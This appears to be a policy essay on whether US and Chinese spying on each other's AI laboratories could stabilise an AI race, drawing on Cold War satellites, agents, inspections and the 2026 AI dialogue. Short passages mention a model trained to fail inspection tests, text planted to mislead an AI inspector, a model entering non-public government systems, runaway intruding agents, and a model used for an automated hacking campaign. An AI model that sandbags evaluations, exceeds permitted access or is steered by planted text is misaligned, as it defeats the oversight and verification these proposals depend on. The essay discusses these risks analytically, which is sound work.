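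In private Khrushchev said something different. In July 1962 he told the American ambassador that he had seen Soviet satellite pictures, which showed planes on an airfield but not what they were for. A year later he told a Belgian statesman that he assumed the Americans were photographing his country just as he was photographing theirs. In 1964 he offered, through a journalist, to swap pictures of runways with President Johnson. American officials suspected that Moscow was withholding public approval to use it in bargaining. The State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* sets out the American policy, which was to win acceptance of the principle of reconnaissance from space and resist Soviet pressure to outlaw it.

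The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) put this tolerance into law. Under Article XII, each side would use its "national technical means of verification" to check the other's compliance. The phrase covered satellites without naming them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately hide things from them, and an agreement on offensive missiles signed the same day repeated these promises. Article XIII set up a commission that could deal with accidental interference. The physicists Richard Garwin and Roald Sagdeev treat the treaty as the precedent for accepting such means of checking, in an article on verifying its limits in space (Garwin and Sagdeev).

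The promises protected watching only when it was done to check compliance with the treaty, and neither side had to change its existing construction practices to make itself easier to see. They also did not end all threats to satellites. The Soviet Union had tested an anti-satellite weapon before the agreement and resumed testing in 1976. The American government did not publicly admit that it photographed other countries from space until 1978.

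### Why agents are harder to accept

When the first satellites were launched, no rule forbade them from flying over other countries. A 1944 convention gave every state control of the air above its territory, and the Soviet Union insisted on this right because German planes had photographed its bases before the surprise attack of June 1941. But nobody had settled who controlled space. Sputnik crossed other countries without their permission, and four days after its launch Donald Quarles, an American deputy defence secretary, noted with satisfaction that Moscow had established the freedom of orbit. This made it hard for Moscow to object when American satellites followed. Spying through agents, by contrast, is illegal in almost every country where it takes place.

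By 1962 both the United States and the Soviet Union had photographic satellites. Sislin and Caddell think norms against overflight never extended to space because each power believed it had more to gain from access than to lose. Khrushchev also thought a country could still hide what mattered most. A picture of a missile base showed that the missiles existed, but not how to build them.

Whether rivals accept being watched also depends on whether the spying has to stay secret. *Spying from Space*, a study of satellites and disputes between states, calls satellites "public" espionage because they remain largely effective when the target knows about them. An agent usually becomes useless once discovered. The government she spies on has to dismiss her, arrest her or feed her false reports, so even a government that benefits from being watched can hardly leave a known agent in place. An essay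 from the Lowy Institute argues that open surveillance can also discourage an attack, because a state that knows others will see its preparations has less reason to plan a surprise, and the others then have less reason to strike first.

Finally, a state could destroy a rival's spy satellites to protect its secrets only if it was willing to lose its own satellites. A state that catches an agent risks much less. Its rival may arrest or expel somebody in return, but both sides' other agents keep working.

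### An agent who may have calmed Moscow

The case of Rainer Rupp suggests that a spy can reassure the government he works for even when the side he spies on does not tolerate him. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet secret service, began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In November 1983, when relations were very bad, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Rupp, a West German economist at NATO headquarters in Brussels, had been spying for East Germany for years under the code name Topaz. He says his handlers urgently asked whether NATO was about to attack, and that he answered that he saw no sign of it.

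He was in a good position to know, since NATO could hardly prepare for a nuclear war without some change at its headquarters. A German court sentenced him in 1994 to twelve years in prison for passing on NATO secrets, so there is little doubt about his access. The evidence that he calmed Moscow is weaker. It comes mostly from his own account and those of former East German officers, whose service destroyed most of its files as it shut down. No published Soviet document is known to show that his message changed a decision.

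Historians also disagree about how alarmed Soviet leaders were. In a secret 1990 report, released in 2015, the American president's intelligence advisers concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger in 1983 without realising it. Vojtech Mastny, in *How Able Was "Able Archer"?* (2009), and Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), doubt that Soviet leaders thought an attack was imminent. If they are right, Rupp did not prevent a panic, though reports from well-placed agents may help explain why there was none.

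Another agent, Oleg Gordievsky, was a KGB officer in London who worked for the British. He told them about the KGB's search and how seriously some in Moscow took the danger. The KGB began to suspect him in 1985, and he escaped. Britain then expelled 31 Soviet officials and others, and Moscow expelled as many Britons, but Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, still met in Geneva two months later. By then governments customarily responded to spying with expulsions, and these did not stop them from talking. But nobody tolerated the spying that Rupp and Gordievsky did. Each could report what he did only because the side he was betraying had not yet found him.

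### What the exposure of Nunn May did

Forty years earlier, exposing a spy may have done more lasting harm. Alan Nunn May spied for Moscow while working on the Canadian part of the bomb project. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with documents that exposed the spy ring. The public learned of it only in February 1946, when, according to Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013), General Groves leaked the case to the press.

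Groves was not very worried about what the ring had learned, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. But the leak helped him in a dispute at home. Senator Brien McMahon had proposed a law to put atomic energy under civilian control with little secrecy. Wellerstein thinks the spy scare changed McMahon's mind. In April his committee added strict secrecy rules and gave the armed forces a formal role. The House then added FBI checks on everyone with access to secret data and a possible death penalty for betraying it. The law also ended the exchange of atomic information with Britain, and the Nuclear Museum attributes this to Nunn May's spying.

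The scandal's effect on the proposal to put atomic energy under international control is harder to judge. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that news of the spies caused a major drop in support for the proposal among the public and the political elite. Even scientists backed it less, as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate some of them. But about 70 per cent of Americans already opposed sharing the secret of the bomb in September 1945, before they heard of the spies. American officials also continued with the proposal after the scandal broke. Government advisers finished their plan for a United Nations body to control uranium in March 1946, and Bernard Baruch presented a revised version in June.

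The Baruch Plan's failure had little to do with spies. The plan let the United States keep its bombs until the end of a long process and required inspections that Stalin would not allow. Andrei Gromyko, who rejected the plan for Stalin, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that historians disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet spying affected American policy, and they think international control would probably have failed even with better policymaking. The exposure of Nunn May therefore probably removed at most a small chance of agreement, though it certainly helped produce a harsher secrecy law.

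Events later that year suggest that publicity did more damage than the spying itself. In December 1946 an American codebreaker, Meredith Gardner, read a 1944 Soviet cable that listed scientists at Los Alamos, a sign of espionage much worse than the Canadian ring's. The government kept the discovery secret to protect the codebreaking, and for years it had no public effect. A government that discovers spies can therefore choose how much of a crisis to create, but the choice may be made by an official who, like Groves, has his own reasons for wanting one.

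### The cybersecurity dilemma

Computer intrusion adds a problem that satellites did not have. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) applies an older idea to intrusion, the security dilemma, in which a state that arms only to protect itself frightens its neighbours into arming too.

1. A government that wants to be able to disrupt a rival's computers in a crisis has to break in long beforehand, because it takes time to get access and learn how a network works.
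2. A government that only wants to protect itself also has reason to break in. It may find out what the rival's hackers are planning and stop them. Documents leaked from the American National Security Agency (NSA) describe how it got into the systems of Chinese military hackers in this way and learned about their targets.
3. The victim who discovers an intruder sees much the same thing in both cases: stolen passwords, hidden software and a connection to the outside. The intruder can often use the same foothold to copy files today and delete them tomorrow.
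4. Because the victim cannot see the intruder's purpose, it prepares for the worse one. It strengthens its own defences, and may break into the intruder's networks to learn what it intends or to be able to hit back.
5. The original intruder discovers this and takes it as proof that it was right to worry.

Suppose a victim gains 1 by leaving an intruder alone, since a rival that can watch is less likely to panic, but would lose 50 if the intruder turned to sabotage. Leaving the intruder alone is worthwhile only if the chance of sabotage is below 2 per cent, and few investigators could be that sure it won't happen.

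States do not always follow these steps to the end. In 2015 American officials discovered that hackers, whom they believed to be Chinese, had stolen the records of more than 21 million people from the federal personnel office. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that one had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for it. He regarded it as ordinary spying on a government, which the 2015 understanding on commercial theft later did not cover. American officials were much more alarmed to find Chinese intruders in water and power systems, because these hold little worth spying on and the most likely reason to be there is to cause damage.

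Rivals can't tell spying from sabotage by looking at the target when the target is an AI laboratory, because a laboratory has both secrets worth stealing and training runs worth ruining.

### Why laboratories are the harder case

The comparison with the Cold War is less favourable to AI than the success of satellites might suggest.

| | Satellite | Agent | Intrusion into an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
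| Does it still work once the target knows? | Largely | Rarely | Rarely |
| What does the target lose? | A view of its sites and forces | Whatever the agent knows | News, methods and perhaps weights |
| Could the same access do damage? | Hardly | Sometimes | Often |
| Can the target stop it without losing its own view of the rival? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

The last row may matter most. Suppose that each of two countries gains 3 from watching the other and loses 1 from being watched. If a country attacks its rival's satellites, it loses its own in return and ends with 0 instead of 3 − 1 = 2, so it leaves them alone. But a country can lock its own laboratories while its spies go on working abroad. Locking up brings it 3 instead of 2 if the rival's laboratories are open, and 0 instead of −1 if they are locked. Each country therefore does better by locking up, whatever the other does, and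 both end with 0 although both would prefer 2. A country that leads has even more reason to lock up, since it has more to lose from being watched and less to learn from watching.

A government could decide to tolerate satellites on behalf of its whole country, but private companies own most AI secrets, and their investors and customers would not forgive them for letting a thief stay in their systems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In that review, critics of the comparison point to the role of private companies and to how hard it is to detect digital technology from outside. Some of the reviewed works also suggest that the nuclear powers agreed to limit the spread of weapons only once they were vulnerable to each other, and that Washington and Beijing have no such shared understanding of AI.

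Laboratories are an easier case in a few respects. Spying on them doesn't require flying over a border, and people don't associate an intrusion into a company with the bombers of 1941. Both governments have long tolerated satellites that photograph the data centres, though the argument for spying concerns what happens inside them.

### How the two sides behaved in 2025 and 2026

American AI companies have been tightening their security. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its newest model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems and a rule that anyone accessing the weights needed a second person's approval. The company aimed these measures mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that they would stop the most capable states. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also increased its security after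 DeepSeek's success. OpenAI had allowed only staff assigned to a project to discuss it, kept some technology on computers without an internet connection, and begun to block unapproved outside connections. These changes would make it harder for spies to steal methods, and would also leave ordinary employees with less news to pass on.

Washington encouraged companies to harden their security. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece on unreleased models, written while the White House was preparing its AI plan, asked the government to tell companies about foreign attempts to spy on them, publish voluntary security guidance and help set up a centre for sharing warnings. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, proposed such a centre and promised to work with developers against hackers and disloyal insiders. Linwei Ding's conviction in January 2026 reinforced the case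 for tighter security. In July 2026 RAND still thought that companies needed to begin work on the third of its five levels of protection, so much of the hardening remained to be done.

Chinese authorities have also tried to stop AI knowledge from leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that the travellers might reveal information about China's progress or be detained by the Americans. According to other press reports that spring, some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. These measures would keep AI experts away from the places where foreign recruiters could most easily meet them.

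Beijing has worried about equipment too. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed that advanced chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether a chip made for the Chinese market contained a backdoor. Nvidia denied it. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the authorities had told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, partly because they worried it could send confidential information abroad. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into China's national time service. That accusation did not concern AI, but the ministry described the intrusion as a threat to vital systems rather than routine spying.

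Official statements fit this pattern, with one partial exception. In June 2025, when a Fox News interviewer asked President Trump about Chinese hacking and theft, he replied, "You don't think we do that to them? We do," and added that this was how the world worked. He was talking about hacking in general, however, and in 2026 his officials accused Chinese companies of stealing AI capabilities. The AI Action Plan advised Americans to guard their own laboratories and directed American agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security.

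China's government says it opposes all hacking and denies stealing. Neither China nor the United States appears to have said it would accept the other's spying on its AI laboratories, even in exchange for the right to spy back. Their silence is not conclusive, since Khrushchev privately accepted American spy satellites while his diplomats condemned them. But he had little means of stopping the satellites, whereas both governments are now spending money and losing goodwill to keep spies out.

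### AI that can break in

AI systems are changing how hard it is to break into a rival's network. In a test described in The Cipher Brief, a model took more than 246 actions to break into a simulated copy of the network of Equifax, an American credit company that hackers breached in 2017. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude for a largely automated campaign, an attribution based on the company's own investigation. AI systems have become more capable since then.

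Automation makes attacks cheaper and lets one team work on many targets at once, so more groups could get into a laboratory that had not improved its defences. But defenders can use the same systems to look for flaws in their own software and to read through records of unusual activity that no human team has time for. Because they own the code, they can also repair a flaw before anybody else finds it. Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly a company repairs what it finds. A leading AI laboratory should do this better than a supplier that manages its buildings or payroll, so spies may go in through the supplier.

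Tolerance of spying is likely to fall whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage. If more groups can break in, a company that finds an intruder will be less sure whether a government is responsible, and a government will find it harder to promise that its own intruders are only reading. An automated intruder may also do something its operators did not intend. If defenders have the advantage, hacking will succeed less often and governments will depend more on recruited people, whom no country has agreed to accept.

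### How long mutual access could last

Both governments will certainly keep trying to get in, since each wants to know what the other is building, but they may not both succeed at the same time. If a laboratory has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding and removing an intruder, who then needs four months on average to get back in, the intruder has access for 20 months out of every 24, or 83 per cent of the time. Two rivals in this position would both have access at once 69 per cent of the time. If better security raises the monthly chance of discovery to 20 per cent and the time to return to ten months, each has access a third of the time, and both have it at once only 11 per cent of the time.

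The difference is greater when both sides need continuous access, as they would during an intelligence recursion that lasts six months. The chance that both can see throughout is about 38 per cent with the weaker security and below 1 per cent with the stronger. These figures are invented, and a service with several independent sources in each laboratory would do much better. But a modest improvement in security on each side greatly weakens a regime that needs both to see.

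The rivals will probably keep breaking into each other's laboratories and expelling the spies they discover, with each side unsure how much the other can see. This spying is most likely to fail to reassure them near a breakthrough, when a laboratory has the most to protect and its government has the least patience with intruders. Each government could slow this by handling discovered spies quietly, as Washington handled the cable that Gardner read, but it would still have to remove them.

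## Could agreed inspection do the same work without the theft?

Few people in this debate think spying is the best way to learn what a rival is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to eventually replace some of it, and Arnold wants both secrecy and mutual observation, which would require something like inspections. Spying might make inspections easier to agree on by getting each side used to being observed, or harder by making each side less willing to admit foreigners. Inspectors might also still need spies to tell them where to look.

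### Why rivals rarely let inspectors in

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control agreements are uncommon because they are hard to monitor safely. Two rivals that arm against each other both pay for it, so both should gain by agreeing to arm less. But each needs to see enough of the other's arming to be sure that it isn't cheating, and what an inspector sees may also help her government attack or outdo the state she inspects. When catching a cheat takes more openness than a state can safely allow, the rivals won't reach an agreement, however much both want one.

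Coe and Vaynman trace this problem through Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their count, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq is the clearest case of inspection turning into spying. Its government had long accused the United Nations weapons inspectors of espionage, and in early 1999 US newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the security services protecting Saddam Hussein.

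Suppose, for illustration, that a pact is worth 2 to each side compared with racing, that a state gains 3 by cheating unnoticed, and that it loses 1 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, the depth of inspection, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete access. A state expects to gain by cheating if 3(1 − d) is greater than d, so d must be more than 0.75 to deter it. Suppose also that the inspected state loses x in exposed secrets under complete access, and xd under inspection of depth d. If x is 2, the loss at a depth of 0.75 is 1.5, which is less than the pact is worth, so both sides can sign. If x is 4, the loss is 3 and neither side will sign.

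### What an inspector would see in a laboratory

AI laboratories probably have a high x. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop the race, with the United States and China leading a coalition to enforce it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably escape human control. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the higher limit, and the largest runs of 2025 took more than a hundred times that limit.

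A company might tell inspectors that its 4,000 H100 chips only answer customers' questions. At half their peak speed, the chips perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they could pass the upper limit in less than three days. An inspector who visits once a month can't rule that out. She has to be there all the time or have a reliable record of what the chips did while she was away.

A company could offer a rival country's inspector several kinds of record. Electricity readings would show her that the chips were busy, but not what they were doing. Traffic between chips would often let her distinguish training from answering questions, because training one large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging updates, while answering questions mostly involves small groups. A company that meant to cheat might disguise that pattern, however. The code and logs would show her what the chips were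 doing, but also the model's design, its mix of data and the order of its training stages. If the company had found a training procedure that needed a third of the usual compute, she would see that too, and might be able to explain it to her own country's engineers in a few sentences.

Checking limits on research would expose even more. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would make models more capable within the compute limit. They would check compliance partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers, but an interviewer cannot judge whether a project breaks the rules without learning what it is.

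Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan. The halt might reduce the harm from leaks, because a recipe for training giant models is less useful to a rival that is not allowed to train them. But it would be more useful than before to a rival that intended to cheat, since better algorithms would let it do more with a small, hidden stock of chips.

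### Proving a claim without giving away the method

Several proposals are meant to lower x by letting a rival check something without seeing the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues would replace the human inspector with an AI system that reads code and commands inside the facility and reports only a verdict, such as whether the site is creating a destabilising new model. The two sides could erase the system's memory after each visit, which they can't do with a human inspector.

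Both sides would still have to trust the AI inspector. The company would need to be sure that only the verdict left the building, and the foreign government would need to be sure that the company had not tampered with the inspector or planted misleading text in the files it read. They would probably have to build it together from parts that both could examine. An AI inspector could also run agreed tests on an unreleased model and report only the score, giving rivals the information about progress that they now try to steal. However, a company that wanted to look weak could train its model to fail the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe later work on how to carry it out as early but promising.

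Checks built into chips would reveal less and need less trust. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and must travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for locating its chips.

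Checking what a chip is doing is harder. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the weights they are working on without revealing them. Inspectors could then pick a stretch of the training run, repeat it on a trusted machine using the company's records, and check whether the fingerprints match. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms of this general kind, but would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

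Any such check also depends on who makes the chip. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about backdoors, and China is buying few of the American chips it is allowed to have. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this is because the Chinese are trying to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If they succeed, Washington would have to trust a check inside a Huawei chip, and Beijing one inside an Nvidia chip.

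A state could also try to reassure its rivals without admitting inspectors. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers ways the United States might do this, including a public promise not to threaten other countries' survival. Breaking the promise would be embarrassing, but an aggressive government could make it anyway and break it once dominant. If such a government would gain more from dominance than it would lose in reputation, rivals could learn nothing from its promise. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. The government's intentions may also change, because new people take office or because the prospect of overwhelming power tempts those already there.

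Accurate spying can make it harder for the United States to reassure a rival. The rival may be unsure whether AI can bring dominance, whether the United States is on course to achieve it, and whether Washington would abuse it. Suppose it puts the chance of each at 50 per cent, which makes the chance of all three 12.5 per cent, and would attack if that combined chance were above 10 per cent. American promises then need only reduce its estimate of the chance of abuse from 50 per cent to just below 40. But if its spies convince it that AI can bring dominance and that the United States will achieve it, the same promises must reduce that estimate to below 10 per cent.

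*Demonstrating Restraint* includes some steps Washington could begin now, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. A rival could read these documents, but it would need access to the government's own systems to tell whether those systems complied.

| Proposal | What the rival would learn | What would stay hidden | Does it exist? |
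|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted inspection | Whether a site keeps to agreed limits, or how a model scores | Code, data and weights, if the inspector is sound | Only as a proposal |
| Location check on chips | Roughly where each chip is | What the chip is doing | Yes, as optional software |
| Workload check on chips | Whether the chips trained a model, and on what scale | The model and the method | As designs and research |
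| Unilateral signals of restraint | What the state says it would do with a lead | Nearly everything about the project | Some could begin now, while others need new technology |

### Why inspectors might still need spies

Scher and colleagues do not expect inspections to replace intelligence work. Someone has to find the world's AI chips before inspectors can monitor them, and the draft gives much of that job to intelligence agencies and the police. They would combine secret intelligence with supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblower tips and challenge inspections, which one party demands because it suspects another.

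The draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At half their peak speed, 16 chips would take almost two years to reach the upper training limit. A hundred such clusters would take about a week if engineers could link them, and each would look legal on its own. Inspectors at registered data centres would never see them, but a spy or a disgruntled engineer might.

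Article X of the draft treats governments' own intelligence as a supplement to the agreed monitoring and protects its sources. Without that protection, a government with an agent inside a secret project would have to choose between keeping quiet and risking the agent's life. If it can pass on a tip in confidence, inspectors may find the evidence themselves, and the accused government may never learn who revealed the project, though it may guess from where the inspectors go first. Other parties also can't judge a tip without knowing its source, and a government could invent one to get inspectors into its rival's most valuable laboratory.

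Spies can also make possible a pact that inspectors alone could not support. In the earlier example with x at 4, inspectors needed a depth of 0.75, at which each side lost more from inspection than it gained from the pact. If spies alone have a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat, inspectors need a depth of only 0.375 to raise the combined chance to 75 per cent. Each side then loses 1.5 from inspection, less than the pact is worth, so both can sign. The spies would also keep stealing methods, but they would do that with or without a pact.

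### Does deterrence lead to inspection?

Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that spying and sabotage can lead to inspections. They call deterrence "a realistic organic pathway" to transparency. In their view, governments will not hurry to adopt inspections without a strong reason, and a rival's ability to wreck their projects gives them one. Governments would also be unwilling to accept a halt in AI development unless they could detect a breach and stop it. Spies and saboteurs can do both before there is a treaty, and inspections could later supplement them. A state that still refused to cooperate would face pressure from the others.

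The Cold War followed roughly this order. Satellites came first, the treaties of 1972 protected them, and a treaty of 1987 let each side's inspectors into the other's missile bases, 27 years after the first satellite photographs. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to hold for "some years" while states move to something they can verify, but it is doubtful that states would have as much time in an AI race as they had in the missile race.

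Their argument has some support in Coe and Vaynman's logic, because a state that spies have already exposed has less left to lose by admitting inspectors. With x at 4, a state loses 3 from an inspection of depth 0.75. If spies already obtain half of what the inspectors would see, the state loses only another 1.5 from inspection and can accept. But this works only if both sides are exposed. If China sees half of what goes on in American laboratories and the United States sees nothing in Chinese ones, the United States loses 1.5 from the new exposure and China loses 3, so China refuses. China would also gain less from inspecting laboratories it can already see into. Many American analysts think the real situation is lopsided like this.

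Some people fear that exposed spying destroys the trust on which agreements depend. They usually cite the Nunn May case of 1946, though the plan for international control of atomic energy had weaknesses of its own. But inspection is meant for states that don't trust each other, which is why Scher and colleagues put verification at the centre of their plan. The more likely harm is that a government that has just caught foreign spies will suspect the next inspector of spying too. The discovery may therefore make both sides want inspection more but accept less of it.

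A scandal at Nvidia in November 2026 offers a little evidence. Jensen Huang resigned as the company's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a woman who may be a Chinese spy (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) quoted a prediction that the scandal would "be in the room" when President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month. The summit went ahead as planned (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and Bessent said afterwards that the allegations had not come up between the two presidents. But on 16 November, during the scandal, the American Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. If this case is typical, leaders can keep talking after a spying allegation, but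 that is weak evidence of whether they would let the other side's inspectors into a laboratory.

### The American–Chinese AI dialogue

In September 2026 the two governments took a first step towards sharing information directly. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. They proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that affect national security, according to *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* in Tom's Hardware. The governments might use it to report a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, or an action by one side's autonomous system that looked like an attack.

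The presidents approved the idea, and both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, another meeting by or in November, and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two announcements, which use almost the same words. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, and Beijing called it the AI Dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

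By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a speech that month, quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's public summary did not list this topic.

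After the Shenzhen summit, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but did not say what these would be. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

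Very little of this would replace what spies now supply. Exchanging advice on how to test a model does not reveal how any particular model scored. A warning about an incident might accidentally reveal something. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June. A private warning about a similar incident would give Beijing some idea of what an American company's unreleased agents could do. But warnings come only after something has gone wrong, so a rival that was pulling ahead without incidents would have nothing to report.

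The channel might do more to limit the damage that spying causes. A company that finds an intruder now has to ask whether it is a spy or somebody's runaway AI system, and a prompt, honest call could prevent a reprisal. But a government whose hackers were caught would also have good reason to blame a runaway system, so the other side would need a way to check the story.

The governments may not know enough about what their own laboratories have achieved to inform each other. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September doesn't require them to report to regulators either. The main federal body for testing AI models has a budget of $15 million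 a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Beijing has more power over its companies, but several agencies share the supervision, and China has no central body dedicated to AI safety.

The channel might begin to do some of the spies' work if it carried routine notices. The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, thinks an AI version could help if it avoided their limitations. Those centres have mostly carried notices that arms control agreements require, such as advance warning of missile launches. An AI equivalent might be a notice that a company was starting a training run above an agreed size, which would reveal the run but not the method. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited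 technical exchanges that give away nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hold them back. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.
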